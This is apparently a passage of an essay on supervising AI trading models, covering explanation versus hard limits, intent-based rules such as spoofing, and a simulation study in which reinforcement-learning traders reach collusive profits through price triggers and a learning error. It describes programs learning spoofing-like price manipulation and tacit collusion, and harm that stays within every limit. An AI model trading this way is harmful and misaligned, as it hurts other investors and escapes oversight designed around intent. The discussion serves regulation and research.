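The proposal covers banking and insurance in general and would be harder to apply to trading. A lender can compare predicted defaults with thousands of actual ones. It may take years to show that a trading model is better than chance, let alone better than a simpler model. A supervisor who waited for unambiguous evidence might never approve a trading model. Accepting a good historical test instead would mean giving up explanation for a benefit that may not exist. Canadian research that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite also gives reason to doubt that complex models always predict better.

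### Explanations or limits

Relying on limits makes the most sense when a program has to be stopped quickly. Knight Capital was losing about $10 million a minute, and a functioning capital limit would have blocked the orders whether the cause was old code, a broken price feed or a badly trained network. A limit is also much easier to check than the faithfulness of an explanation, because an auditor can send the system a test order that exceeds the limit.

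But limits only catch behaviour that somebody has thought to measure. Knight had a control that kept prices within 9.5 per cent of the market, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the opening, including the 212 that caused the loss. Testing has the same weakness, as KataGo's blind spot showed.

A model can also do harm while staying within every limit. It might trade modest amounts on an inside tip, or follow a faulty signal that costs its clients a little every day. To recognise either, a supervisor has to know what the model is responding to. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the Swiss regulator's concern that nobody can critically assess results they can't understand or reproduce.

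If a firm keeps each version of its model and the data that version received, investigators can at least test a proposed reason by rerunning the decision. This would help less with a language model from an outside supplier, because the supplier may withdraw the model, and the model's answers can vary even when the input is the same.

### Rules that depend on intent

Some financial rules make the trader's purpose part of the offence. US law defines spoofing, the practice Sarao admitted to, as making a bid or offer with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts. Honest traders often cancel orders too, so cancelled orders alone don't prove that intent.

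A program trained only to make a profit might learn to move prices in its favour by placing and cancelling large orders. Investigators could show that it does this and that the practice is profitable. But it would be much harder to show that anyone intended it if the firm's staff didn't know what the program had learned.

Collusion poses a similar problem, because enforcers of competition law look for communication or evidence of shared intent. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading programs could earn collusive profits without either.

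An invented example shows what traders gain by holding back. Two traders know that a share is worth $1 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by 10 cents:

| First trader buys | Second trader buys | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,333 | 3,333 | $1,111 | $1,111 |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| 3,750 | 2,500 | $1,406 | $938 |

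The first row shows the competitive result, where neither trader can gain by changing only their own order. Both earn more in the second row, but each then has an incentive to buy extra, as the first trader does in the third row.

In the simulations, several programs trade a new asset in every round and know its true value. They trade alongside noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and investors who respond to the price but pay no attention to news about the asset's value. A market maker sets the price after receiving the total of the orders. Each program keeps a table of estimates Q(s, x), the long-run value of trading the amount x in situation s. The situation consists of the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price. After each round the program updates one entry:

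new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) · Q(s, x) + α · [π + ρ · max Q(s′, x′)]

Here π is the profit just made, and max Q(s′, x′) is the highest estimate for any trade in the next situation, s′. The constant ρ sets how much later profits count, and α sets how much weight the new result gets. The program usually makes the trade with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tries one at random, and does so less often as training goes on.

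The programs learned to hold back in two different ways. The first is a price trigger. Early in training, trading aggressively is profitable because the other programs are still acting at random. When all of them trade aggressively, profits fall, and by occasionally experimenting they learn that holding back is more profitable after rounds in which the price moved only moderately. Holding back keeps price moves moderate, so the pattern sustains itself. After a large move, all the programs trade aggressively for a while, which punishes anyone who bought too much. The price trigger appears only when there is little noise and many investors ignore the news, because the programs must be able to tell from prices how the others traded.

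The second is a learning error, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Ignoring later rounds, suppose a program correctly values an aggressive trade at 10 and a cautious one at 9, with α at 0.1. If noise traders happen to buy at the same time, the price jumps and the aggressive trade loses 40. The program's estimate for that trade drops to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, so it switches to the cautious trade and rarely tries the aggressive one again. A lucky gain of 60 would raise the estimate to 15, but then the program would keep making the trade, and ordinary results would bring the estimate back down. Only the estimates that are too low persist, and because aggressive trades are more exposed to noise, the programs end up too cautious, which happens to benefit them all.

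Either way, profits are above the competitive level, prices reflect less information, and other investors find it harder to trade. Having fewer informed programs strengthens both the price trigger and the learning error. Less noise strengthens the price trigger but weakens the learning error.

In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. This is a fair point about the learning error, and Dou and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier researchers wouldn't count it as collusion either. But Brown's objection doesn't refute the finding that other investors are worse off.

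A more serious limitation is that the evidence comes from simulations. The programs use a simple learning method, have exact information about each asset's value and train in a market whose rules never change. Real trading models have neither exact values nor fixed rules. The July 2025 version of the paper had also not been peer reviewed.

If supervisors had the programs, they could look for a price trigger by changing the previous price and checking whether the programs start trading aggressively. A ban on such punishments would not cover the learning error, which involves none. A rule against excess profits would cover both, but a supervisor would need to know what the programs would have earned under competition. Nobody can calculate that reliably for a real market, as Dou and colleagues could for their simulated one.
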